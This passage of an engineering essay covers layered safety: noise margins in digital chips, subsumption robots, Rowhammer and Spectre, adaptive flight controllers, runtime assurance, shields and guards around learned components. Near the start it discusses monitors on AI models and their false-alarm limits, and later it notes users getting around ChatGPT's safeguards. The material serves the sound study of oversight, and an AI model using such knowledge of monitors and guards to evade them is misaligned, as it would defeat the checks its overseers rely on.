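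Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitors on models in regular use. The tools also help investigators work out why agents misjudged their surroundings in recent incidents. But Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The false-alarm calculation applies to them too. If such a monitor checked a million conversations a day and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, people would have to review about 10,000 false alarms daily.

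## What do layers of abstraction add, and what do they hide?

A monitor responds to a disturbance after detecting it, but layers can sometimes remove a disturbance before it affects the rest of the system. An *abstraction layer* is a level of a system that hides its workings behind a simple interface, as the hospital robot's braking layer does for its route planner. Hiding details makes a system easier to change and repair, but the hidden details can still cause failures.

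### Noise that disappears at every stage

Suppose a sensor reports the robot's speed as a voltage, with one volt for each metre per second, and ten circuits copy the signal in turn. If each copy can add an error of up to 0.05 V, the final reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s. The circuits can't correct the error because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explains, a slightly wrong voltage is a valid voltage for a slightly different speed.

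Digital circuits use only two values, 0 and 1, and their outputs must meet a stricter standard than their inputs. Shelton (2015) lists the guaranteed voltages for TTL, a long-established type of chip. A TTL chip sends a 0 as at most 0.4 V, but accepts anything up to 0.8 V as a 0. It sends a 1 as at least 2.4 V, but accepts anything from 2.0 V up as a 1. Suppose a chip sends a 0 at 0.4 V and interference adds 0.3 V. The next chip reads the resulting 0.7 V as a 0 and sends a fresh 0 at no more than 0.4 V, so the interference can't add to the noise on the next wire. The signal can pass through a thousand chips if no wire adds or removes more than 0.4 V, whatever the source of the noise.

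Sussman takes this as a model for robust parts in general, which should accept a wide range of inputs and produce a much narrower range of outputs. The drawbacks are that each wire carries only one of two values and that, according to slides from MIT (2023), cancelling noise requires components that put energy into the circuit.

The protection also has a sharp limit. Between 0.8 V and 2.0 V is a "forbidden zone", where a chip may read either a 0 or a 1, and not always the same one. If a chip copies its input, its output must rise by at least 2.0 V while its input rises by 1.2 V across this zone, so somewhere in the zone it must amplify small disturbances by a factor of at least 1.67. With 0.5 V of noise, a 0 can arrive as 0.9 V, and the chip is no longer guaranteed to read it correctly. As noise increases, a digital picture can stay perfect and then suddenly break up, while an analogue one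 gets steadily fuzzier.

### Replacing what lies beneath

Sussman also admires TTL because its makers sold several families of chips with the same functions and packaging but different speeds and power needs. An engineer could design a circuit first and choose the family later. Shelton's figures show when such a swap is safe:

| Family | Sends 0 at | Accepts 0 at | Sends 1 at | Accepts 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
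| Standard TTL | 0.4 V or less | 0.8 V or less | 2.4 V or more | 2.0 V or more |
| 74LS TTL | 0.5 V or less | 0.8 V or less | 2.7 V or more | 2.0 V or more |
| High-speed CMOS | 0.1 V or less | 1.0 V or less | 4.9 V or more | 3.5 V or more |

The two TTL families can exchange signals. The CMOS chip can send to either of them but can't reliably receive from them, because a TTL chip may send a 1 at a voltage too low for the CMOS chip to accept. Two chips can therefore compute the same function without being interchangeable.

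Software has similar interfaces. Programs use virtual memory addresses, which a lower layer translates into real locations. The blog post *Designing software for ease of extension and contraction* (2016) quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who notes that this translation was the lowest of three levels in an older design and now happens in hardware. A program that uses only virtual addresses does not depend on where the translation takes place.

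Robots with very different bodies can share an upper layer. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes experiments in which the same calculation guided a drone and a four-legged robot around obstacles. It treated each machine as a point that could move in any direction and produced a safe velocity. The machine's own controller then worked out how to achieve that velocity with its propellers or legs.

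### When an upper layer fails

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) described a design he called *subsumption*, in which each layer is a complete behaviour. The lowest layer kept the robot away from objects, the next made it wander, and the third chose a distant place and steered the robot towards it. Brooks finished each layer before adding the next and did not change the finished layer afterwards. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one for a set time. If the higher layer stops sending signals, the lower layer's own signals get through again, so a robot that can no longer explore can still wander without hitting things.

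Sonar errors sometimes made the top layer choose a goal behind a wall. The robot drove up to the wall and stopped. Another module detected that the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a new search, without any information about what had gone wrong. However, the robot was tested for only a few hours, in a laboratory and a machine room, and the people it avoided took care to move slowly. The design works best when a failed layer goes silent. A layer that keeps sending wrong headings stays in control, although the lowest layer can still halt the robot if something is directly ahead.

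Subsumption also makes it harder to replace a lower layer. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes a critic who found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a lower layer meant redesigning the whole controller. Herbert, a subsumption robot that fetched soda cans, has no recorded error-free run. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, had upper layers that sent input or advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their results. They completed dozens of trials without failing, though Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much harder.

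Gat also recommends that lower layers detect their own failures, because no routine on a real robot works every time. A higher layer can then try something else.

### Several descriptions of the same thing

A system can also keep several descriptions of a situation and switch when one stops working. This resembles degeneracy, but the alternatives are ways of representing a problem as well as ways of solving it. Minsky (1990) argues in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that a system with a single unified scheme cannot recover when that scheme fails. Like Sussman, he partly blames the inflexibility of AI systems on an excessive concern with provability, although he expected provability to become a proper concern once the field matured.

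A draft of Minsky's *The Emotion Machine* (2005) gives the example of judging distance. People use an object's apparent size, its haziness, the difference between the views from their two eyes, and many other clues. Each clue can mislead, but people have so many that they seldom walk into doors. The difficulty is knowing which clue to trust and switching to it quickly. Minsky suggests that the brain links matching parts of different descriptions, so it doesn't have to start again after each switch. This is a conjecture about brains, and he offers no test of it in a machine.

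The same idea could help the hospital robot with a glass wall that its range sensor can't detect. A floor plan might show the wall, but the plan helps only if the software links places on it to directions from the sensor, and if engineers have decided which source takes priority when the two disagree.

Even a single number can have several descriptions. The tags that Sussman would use to record a program's choices can also hold a number's origin and the assumptions behind it. Equal numbers may need different tags, because a product's price and its shipping weight could both be 12 but depend on different facts. Chris Hanson and Sussman later developed this idea into *layered data*, in which a number has a basic value and further layers, such as its units and origin. Each layer does its own part of a calculation, as in this example of the robot's braking distance:

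| Layer | Speed v | Deceleration a | Result v²/(2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 5.9 | 0.34 |
| Units | m/s | m/s² | m |
| Origin | Speed sensor | Assumed dry floor | Speed sensor, assumed dry floor |

Programmers can add the last two layers without rewriting the formula. They can use the units layer to find a speed that someone entered in kilometres per hour. If a cleaner mops the floor, the program can find every result that relied on a dry floor, but only if someone recorded that assumption and something reports that the floor is wet.

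### Proofs built in layers

Formal verification needs layers too, or a proof about a compression program would have to include the physics of the chip. Suppose engineers have proved that a lower layer with specification S₁ meets a requirement R₁ in the environment E. Other engineers can then use R₁ as an environment assumption in their proof about the layer above:

E, S₁ ⊢ R₁ and R₁, S₂ ⊢ R₂, so E, S₁, S₂ ⊢ R₂

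For digital circuits, MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simple argument of this kind. A circuit of any size turns valid inputs into valid outputs if every chip in it does and no path leads from a chip back to itself. The proof follows the signal from chip to chip, using each chip's guaranteed output as the next one's valid input. CompCert's proof lets programmers do something similar with software, because a result about a C program can also be shown to hold for the compiled machine code.

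If engineers replace the lower layer, they have to redo only its proof, as long as the new version still meets R₁. Proof can therefore make a system easier to change, contrary to what Sussman's argument might suggest. But a layered proof needs a specification at every boundary, and Sussman warns that specifications of software components are often enormously complicated.

### How good must the lower layer be?

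Matni and colleagues give a theorem that quantifies what an upper layer needs from a lower one. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle. The upper layer requests only velocities that bring the robot closer at a rate of αh or less. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, but only 1 m/s from 1 m away. A robot that followed these requests perfectly would never hit the obstacle.

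Real motors take time to respond. Suppose the actual velocity differs from the requested one by e at first, and the difference then shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where this last e is the number 2.718. In the simplest case of the theorem, the robot stays safe if λ is greater than α and its starting distance is at least

e/(λ − α)

For an initial error of 1 m/s and α = 1, this gives:

| Speed of correction λ, per second | Starting distance needed |
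|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 m |
| 2 | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 10 m |
| 1 or less | No guarantee |

If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the lower layer may correct errors more slowly than the proof assumes. The guarantee could then fail even though the upper layer hasn't changed. Matni and colleagues list uncertainty about the model as an important open problem for layered control.

They also report an experiment in which a four-legged robot had to place its feet on stepping stones. With a safety rule in both the planning layer and the fast control layer, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five times with the rule only in the control layer and six times with the rule only in the planning layer. These are small numbers. If the rule worked no better in both layers than in the control layer alone, and both set-ups took 140 steps, all five misses would still fall in one of these two set-ups by chance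 about one time in 16.

Combining different layers can also overcome the weaknesses of each. In a simplified model of mountain biking, the rider feels bumps only when they arrive but sees turns in advance. Nerve signals can be fast or precise, but not both. If a signal arrives T steps late and carries R bits, the largest error is T + 1/(2^R − 1) for bumps, and 1/(2^R − 1) for turns seen early enough. Here the largest bump or turn in each step counts as 1. Suppose a fast signal has a delay of one step and carries one bit, while a precise one has a delay of three steps and carries eight bits:

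| Signal for bumps | Signal for turns | Largest total error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 3.00 |
| Precise | Precise | 3.01 |
| Precise | Fast | 4.00 |
| Fast | Precise | 2.00 |

The best combination uses fast reflexes for surprises and slower, more precise vision for what the rider can foresee. In a steering game that tested the model, players' errors when they faced both bumps and turns correlated only moderately (0.57) with the sum of their errors from each alone. The calculation covers unpredicted bumps, but only if none is larger than the assumed limit.

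### Guarantees broken from below

Programmers say that an abstraction *leaks* when details it should hide affect the layers above. Matni and colleagues make a similar point about control, where a planner's simple model of a robot fails if the lower layer can't follow the planned path.

The Rowhammer attack shows how a leak in an abstraction can undermine a proof. Computer memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. In Rowhammer, which researchers described in 2014, a program reads some rows so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which the program may have no permission to change. An operating system may correctly refuse every forbidden write to memory, but a proof that this protects other programs assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it.

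Spectre, which became public in January 2018, exploits processors that save time by predicting what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is within a ten-item list before reading the item there. An attacker trains the processor to predict that requests will be valid, then requests a position outside the list that holds a secret byte. The processor predicts that this request is valid too, reads the byte, and uses it to choose one of 256 memory locations to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the contents of the chosen location stay in its fast cache. The attacker times access to all 256 locations, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

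Rowhammer changes stored data that the memory is specified to keep unchanged. With Spectre, the processor returns the right results but leaks secrets through timing, which the usual specification of its instructions leaves out. Engineers can fix a flaw like Rowhammer by improving the lower layer. To fix one like Spectre, they must also change the interface's specification and then check any higher-layer proof that depends on secrecy.

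### Hidden damage and shared layers

A layer that corrects errors can also hide how close it is to its limit. The hospital robot must slow at 4 m/s² to stop within half a metre from 2 m/s. With new brakes, full pressure gives 5.9 m/s², so the brake controller needs about 68% of full force. As the brakes wear, the controller presses harder, so the robot still stops in the same distance and the planner's records of stopping distance don't change. Once full pressure gives only 4.1 m/s², the controller needs 98% of it, and slightly more wear will leave the robot unable to stop before it hits the wall.

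Memory that corrects flipped bits has the same problem if nobody counts the corrections. Gat advises that a layer should report its failures, but a failure report from the brake controller would come too late, because every stop succeeds until the last one. The controller should also report how much braking force it has left. This complicates the interface a little, but it gives a self-monitoring system a useful warning.

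A shared layer can also make all the systems that depend on it fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update to one company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The programs on those computers differed widely, but they all needed the operating system to run. Sussman calls the savings from such uniformity "short-sighted and illusory", because an attacker can use the same weakness everywhere. His criticism underrates the benefits of uniformity, since a shared layer also lets engineers fix a fault once for everyone.

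Matni and colleagues use Lego to show why the two effects go together. Builders can combine thousands of kinds of parts because they all connect in the same way. Shaving a little plastic off a brick does no harm in most places, but can stop it from holding if the plastic comes off the studs. Engineers can reduce the risk by putting different implementations beneath the same interface. As with N-version programming, though, a mistake in the shared specification could still affect them all.

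## Can an adaptive controller be used safely outside its proven conditions?

Sussman wants an autopilot to make "a good-faith attempt" to fly an aircraft that is damaged in a way its designer did not anticipate. Pilots and engineers have made such attempts since the 1960s, some in emergencies and some in planned tests. Several involved an adaptive controller, which changes its own settings during flight. The results range from smooth landings to a fatal crash.

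### Steering with the engines

The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that pilots use to steer. Any one system was enough for a safe landing. On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over Iowa. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), fragments cut the lines of two systems in the tail. The pumps of the third were attached to the broken engine, so that system failed too. The manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration had considered losing all three systems so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it.

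The crew found they could still steer a little with the two engines under the wings. More thrust on the left engine swings the nose to the right, and the shape of the wings then makes the aircraft bank and turn that way. More thrust on both engines makes it climb. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the two throttles, one in each hand.

Without working control surfaces, an aircraft tends to repeat a cycle about once a minute in which it dives a little, speeds up, gains lift, climbs and slows down. Pilots normally stop this motion, called the phugoid, without noticing it. The crew of Flight 232 had to counter it with well-timed changes in thrust, which could take 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect. They therefore had to make any correction for the last half-minute of the flight before they could know it was needed. The aircraft came in at 215 knots,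 sinking at 8.2 m/s, and its right wing dropped just before touchdown. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

The NTSB then asked DC-10 pilots to fly the same emergency in a simulator. They could control the speed, the direction, the touchdown point or the rate of descent, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. The investigators concluded that training would not have helped.

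*Touchdown* (Tucker, 1999) describes how Bill Burcham, a NASA propulsion engineer, read about the crash and sketched a remedy on a cocktail napkin. In his system, called Propulsion Controlled Aircraft, a computer works the throttles. The pilot turns one dial to set the angle of climb or descent and another to set the direction. The computer corrects the angle by changing the thrust of both engines equally, and corrects the direction by giving one engine more thrust than the other. It also measures how fast the nose is rising or falling, so it can damp the phugoid early.

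*Flight Testing a Propulsion-Controlled Aircraft Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and Maine, 1994) reports tests on an F-15 fighter with all its control surfaces locked. The F-15 first landed with the system in April 1993, according to Kolano in FlightGlobal. The test pilot had thought he was unlikely to land it safely by moving the throttles himself.

The larger test used an MD-11, a three-engined airliner descended from the DC-10. NASA's *MD-11 Propulsion Controlled Aircraft* records its first two landings, on 29 August 1995, as the first by any transport aircraft under engine power alone. Burcham, Maine and colleagues (1996), in *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System*, give the details, which contrast sharply with Flight 232:

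| Landing | Rate of descent | Distance from centreline |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 232, throttles moved by hand | 8.2 m/s | Slightly left, right wing low |
| MD-11, first landing | 1.4 m/s | 8 m |
| MD-11, second landing | 1.2 m/s | On the centreline |
| MD-11, later landing guided by the airport's radio beams | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 m |

The figure for Flight 232 is an average over its last 20 seconds. In the first MD-11 landing, a safety pilot also raised the nose slightly with the normal controls. Flight 232's crew could not lower the flaps or trim the tail for a slow approach. The MD-11 pilots had done both before they let go of the controls, which made their task easier.

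The researchers turned off all three hydraulic systems at high altitude. Their simulator had predicted that the ailerons, the panels that roll the aircraft, would float upwards and make it fly faster. The ailerons did float upwards, but the aircraft slowed down by about as much as it had been predicted to speed up. It was already near its minimum speed, so the pilots had to turn one hydraulic system back on and reset the tail before they could continue. The thrust controller then flew the aircraft normally with all the hydraulics off, but a crew in a real emergency could not have turned a system back on first.

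A control engineer on the project estimated that 96 of 100 such landings would be safe and the other four survivable, but turbulence was still a problem. The aircraft responded so slowly to turn commands that pilots needed three or four approaches before they could line up with the runway consistently. Tucker adds that two-thirds of airliners then in service lacked the digital engine controls the full system needed, and that airlines had to weigh the system's cost against a very rare failure.

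Burcham's system is not adaptive, because its basic method stays the same whatever has happened to the aircraft. It is an example of degeneracy, because the engines take over a job the control surfaces normally do. The engineers had to foresee that an aircraft might lose its hydraulics, but not every way this could happen. Later simulations extended the method to an aircraft with no working engine on one wing, by pumping fuel across to shift its weight towards the engine that still ran.

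### Learning to fly with a frozen tail

NASA went further with the F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System, in which a small neural network learned during the flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* dates its first tests with deliberately introduced failures to 2006. The controller contained a model of how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. It compared this with the actual response, and the network corrected the commands to reduce the difference. For each weight W, an adjustable number in the network, the learning rule was

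change in W = −G(UB + L|U|W) × Δt

Here U is the error in the response, B is an input such as the pilot's command, G sets the speed of learning, and Δt is one-eightieth of a second. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second term, with strength L, pulls the weight back towards zero to keep it from growing too large. The rule doesn't identify the damage, so in principle it can respond to damage that nobody has imagined.

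In the tests that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe, the software froze the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. When the pilot pulled back on the stick, the nose rose half as strongly as expected and the aircraft also rolled. Two pilots tried to hold a precise position beside another aircraft. They rated the handling from 1, which is excellent, to 10, which means they lost control:

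| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 2° from normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 7 for roll |
| 4° from normal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 for pitch, 4 for roll |

Both pilots had rated the undamaged aircraft 2. The network often improved the pitch response, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of Pilot B's flights it helped cause an oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections kept rocking the aircraft from side to side.

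The cause was a safeguard called a "dead zone", a range of errors the network ignored so that it would not react to trivial ones. The engineers set the limit at 120% of the largest error they had seen when a healthy aircraft manoeuvred fairly hard in the simulator. A later calculation showed that changing one weight would have cured the rocking, but the network never made that change because the errors fell inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would have let it do so, at the risk of making it react to ordinary flying. Engineers face the same choice when they set the threshold of an alarm.

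The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without the network, and the researchers noticed that the pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally. The diagonal movements made it harder for the network to help and changed the data it learned from. Two pilots and a few ratings are not enough to establish how common either effect would be.

The network did better when the damage made the aircraft less stable. In Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, the software changed how the small wings near the nose responded, which made the aircraft progressively harder to keep steady. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which is how far the timing of the controller's response can slip, as part of a 360° cycle, before control becomes unstable:

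| Setting (further from zero is less stable) | Phase margin, no learning | Phase margin, learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.00 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.50 | 17° | 46° |

These measurements describe the aircraft after a fixed series of training manoeuvres. When the pilot repeated the last manoeuvre, moving the stick faster and faster, the network kept changing. The aircraft followed its model more closely, but the controller reacted more strongly to fast movements, which might eventually have shaken the structure. The network was designed to reduce one kind of error and did not measure how close the system was to instability.

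Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, sum up these early flights in the same way. The network showed promise when damage made the aircraft unstable, but gave little or no help with frozen surfaces and tended to cause oscillations. These problems put the aircraft in little danger because the engineers had limited the size of the network's weights and ran it on a separate processor. The flight-critical computers had their own limits and monitors, and could disconnect the network. According to Bosworth's summary slides, the monitors disconnected it only after very aggressive stick movements.

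In 2008 Rockwell Collins, working for the US research agency DARPA, made an unmanned subscale F/A-18 jettison about 60% of one wing in flight. The model's adaptive controller regained control and landed it without a pilot. The test supports Sussman's hope more directly than the F-15's simulated failures do, because the aircraft really lost part of its wing. However, the engineers chose the damage, and a small model can survive rougher flying than a full-sized fighter because it is stronger and lighter for its size.

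Learning systems have since flown full-sized fighters. In May and June 2025, an AI agent from the company Helsing flew a Saab Gripen E through long-range air combat exercises, with a pilot on board who could take over. The aircraft was healthy, so the flights provide little evidence about how such a system would handle damage.

### The controller that made things worse

An adaptive controller can also fail in an emergency. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. At high altitude the air is so thin that the plane's control surfaces had little effect, so the controller needed a high gain, meaning it had to respond strongly to each error. In thick air the same gain would have made the aircraft shake. Engineers usually dealt with this by working out suitable gains for each condition beforehand.

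One of the three X-15s had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it kept raising the gain until it detected an oscillation of about one cycle every two seconds, then lowered it. Someone might set a microphone's volume the same way, turning it up until it starts to howl and then down a little. The method worked well for years, and pilots generally rated this X-15 at least as highly as the other two, especially during reentry.

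On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the X-15's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached 81 km, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 36 km, but the aircraft was upside down and diving. The MH-96 adaptive controller then began a self-sustaining oscillation that prevented any further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 20 km, and Adams died.

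Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its controller and cut the right-hand control surface's effectiveness by 80%. This reproduced the drift, the dive and the oscillation. When they then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller with a proof of stability, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the flight.

Their design addresses a problem that adaptive controllers can have when a control surface reaches its limit. Suppose the controller commands the surface to move 40° but it can move only 30°. The aircraft responds too weakly, and a simple adaptive controller may respond by commanding even more movement. The new controller calculates how much of the error comes from the limit, subtracts that part, and adapts using only the rest.

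They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers, which goes beyond their evidence. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so the 80% loss was their guess at the effect of the electrical fault. Their proof also assumes that damage makes the control surfaces less effective but leaves their limits known. And they used a simple control program in place of the pilot, although human factors seem to have mattered. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reviewed the accident for NASA to settle remaining questions about the aircraft and its crew. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and traced the accident partly to how the systems interacted and to oversights in the design of the pilot's interface, where a better controller would not have corrected a misleading display.

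The MH-96 had no independent check on its performance. Its rule for changing the gain was also its only test of whether the gain was right, so nothing else took over when the rule failed.

### A proven controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller that nobody has proved correct. That controller runs the machine in normal conditions, with a simple, proven controller as a backup. A switch monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller is guaranteed to keep it safe. This is a form of *runtime assurance*, in which engineers prove the backup system rather than the main controller.

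According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller is new and sophisticated, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller has to keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

In the delivery robot, the complex part could be a learned planner that weaves between trolleys. The simple part applies the brakes fully. If the switch and brakes need a time t to respond, a robot at speed v first travels vt and then needs its braking distance, so the switch must act when the distance to the wall falls to

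d = vt + v²/(2μg)

With a delay of 0.1 s, this gives:

| Speed | Dry floor, μ = 0.6 | Wet floor, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.35 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.34 m | 0.72 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.54 m | 1.22 m |

The planner can learn, make mistakes or run someone else's code, and the robot will still stop before the wall, as long as the planner can't exceed 2 m/s or interfere with the switch and brakes. In the scheme E, S ⊢ R, the specification S covers only the switch, the brakes and the speed limit, so the proof holds however the planner goes wrong, including in ways that nobody foresaw. If the planner could still accelerate during the delay, the engineers would have to include the extra speed in the calculation. They should also run the planner on its own processor, as NASA did with the F-15's network, so that a crash or memory fault in the planner can't disable the switch.

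The proof still depends on how slippery the floor is. Suppose the engineers set the switch for a dry floor and a cleaner then mops the corridor. At 2 m/s the switch acts 0.54 m from the wall, as designed. The robot covers 0.2 m before the brakes respond, which leaves 0.34 m, but it needs 1.02 m to stop on the wet floor. It hits the wall at 1.6 m/s, with two-thirds of its kinetic energy remaining.

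The engineers could set the switch for the worst floor they expect, which would keep the robot safe on both floors but make it slower around people and furniture. With 0.3 m of clear space ahead, the dry-floor rule allows about 1.4 m/s and the wet-floor rule about 0.9 m/s. They could instead let the robot estimate the grip and adjust the rule, which saves time on dry floors. But the guarantee holds only if the estimate is never higher than the true grip, and an estimate from past braking would be too high on the first wet patch.

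Designers usually require a larger margin for returning control to the planner than for taking it away. If the switch returns control as soon as the robot is just inside the recovery region, the planner may drive the robot straight out again, making it stop and start repeatedly.

### When the damaged part is the safety net

Simplex does not directly solve Sussman's problem, because damage to an aircraft may also make the backup controller useless. Engineers calculate the recovery region for a particular aircraft. If that aircraft loses part of a wing, the region may shrink or disappear, but the switch will keep using the original calculation. On Flight 232, switching to a proven conventional controller would have given control to a program that could not move any of the control surfaces.

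In such cases the order has to be reversed, so that the proven controller flies the aircraft and the system tries the unproven one only when the proven one has clearly lost control. This would give Sussman most of what he wants while keeping the proofs for normal flight.

False alarms are a problem here too, because such damage is so rare. If it occurs once in ten million flights, and the monitor wrongly reports it once in a million flights, about ten of every eleven switches will hand a healthy aircraft to the unproven controller. The harm depends on how well that controller flies a healthy aircraft. The MD-11's thrust controller would have done little harm, because it served as an acceptable autopilot for more than 25 hours. The X-15's controller had also flown well for years, but that was little evidence of how it would behave after a failure.

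### Filtering one action at a time

Taking over completely is excessive if a learned controller has proposed only one bad action. A *shield* checks each action before it takes effect, blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state, and allows the rest. Engineers usually calculate the shield beforehand from a model, working backwards from the unsafe states.

Suppose the hospital robot moves on a grid at 0, 1 or 2 squares per step and can change its speed by one each step. If it is moving at speed 2, it needs one free square to stop, because it slows to 1, moves one square, and then slows to 0. Before it chooses speed 2 for the next step, it must therefore have three free squares, two for that step and one for stopping. The shield's whole rule is:

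| Free squares ahead | Speeds allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 or 2 |

A robot moving at speed 2 can't drop to 0 immediately, but the rule keeps it out of situations where it would need to. The learned controller can still pick any allowed speed, turn, or wait. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on programs that learn by trial and error, in tasks such as moving around a grid, steering a simulated car and filling a water tank. The shielded programs did not break the safety rules even while they were learning, when such programs normally make many mistakes. Several also learned faster, probably because the shield kept them from spending time on disastrous choices.

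A shield may fail if its model is inaccurate. Suppose that on a wet floor, each attempt to slow down may fail once before it works. A robot with three free squares chooses speed 2, moves two squares, and then tries to slow down. If the attempt fails, it moves at speed 2 again with only one square free and hits the wall. If the model included this slipping, the shield would require six free squares before allowing speed 2. The researchers' perfect safety records came from simulations that behaved as their models predicted, so they confirm the method but don't measure how often it would fail in reality.

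An automatic system on the F-16 fighter gives some evidence from real use, with a human pilot in place of the unproven controller. Many F-16s have carried the system since 2014. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, waits until the last moment at which a recovery is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The system depends on a good map of the terrain and an aircraft that can still pull up, but its designers did not need to know why a pilot had stopped flying.

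### What the guard can see

A guard must also be able to detect danger. The robot's switch uses a range sensor to measure the distance to a wall. If the corridor ends in a glass wall that the sensor can't detect, the switch will not act, even though a planner with a camera might have detected the door handle. In this case, the trusted switch has less information than the planner it is supposed to control.

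*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends placing as little trust as possible in a learned component and surrounding it with simpler guards. Critical systems can require a failure rate below one in a billion uses. Testing alone cannot establish such a rate, so engineers normally also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for the inside of a learned component.

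But a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning, so the guard has some of the same weaknesses as the system it monitors. They propose layers of guards. The first may use AI for perception, but others that are simpler or work differently monitor it, and the last are conventional systems that engineers can understand and check thoroughly. They also suggest defining small sets of operating conditions, so that each perception component has a narrower job.

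Suppose the hospital adds a camera that misses one glass wall in 100 and an ultrasonic sensor that misses one in 50. If the misses are independent, both fail on one wall in 5,000. A thick curtain in front of the glass could change both miss rates at once, a problem known as common-mode failure. A last layer could work without recognizing obstacles. A bumper cuts the motor on contact, and a governor holds the robot to 0.5 m/s wherever staff have not checked the route. At that speed the robot has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 m/s.

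Each layer then protects something different and relies on different conditions:

| Layer | What it protects | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | Quick, convenient routes | No proof |
| Switch with the dry-floor rule | No collision | A sensor that detects the wall, and μ of at least 0.6 |
| Switch with the wet-floor rule | No collision | A sensor that detects the wall, and μ of at least 0.2 |
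| Governor and bumper | No hard collision | A working governor, bumper and motor cut-off |

The last layer needs the fewest assumptions about the corridor, but it guarantees the least. With it, the robot would at worst bump gently into a glass wall, an invisible step-ladder or an object that did not exist when the engineers designed the robot. The layer would not help on a staircase, because its requirement, "no hard collision", does not cover falling. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that a guard needs a well-defined safety requirement, since otherwise it can't detect when the system has entered a dangerous state.

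They also warn that many accidents happen when every component works as specified but the components interact unexpectedly, often because the designers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A guard can have the same fault. If two robots meet in a corridor, each one's switch may correctly stop it, and the two stopped robots may block a patient's bed on its way to surgery. Neither robot has violated its own specification, and a monitor inside either one would detect no fault.

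For failures that get past every guard, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, which includes limiting the harm, repairing the system and changing the design. A hospital, for example, can move the robots and write a rule about beds. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider resilience enough where a single failure would be irreversible or do very great harm. In those cases, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses, so that people can act before the first failure.

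## Can an AI system be proved safe in a world that cannot be fully modelled?

The hospital robot's braking switch is reliable only while the floor and the sensor behave as its designers assumed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving much more capable AI systems this kind of guarantee, with its assumptions stated openly. The 17-member group, which includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. The group would like AI to develop as bridge building did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped engineers cut that rate to less than 0.4%.

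### A model, a specification and a verifier

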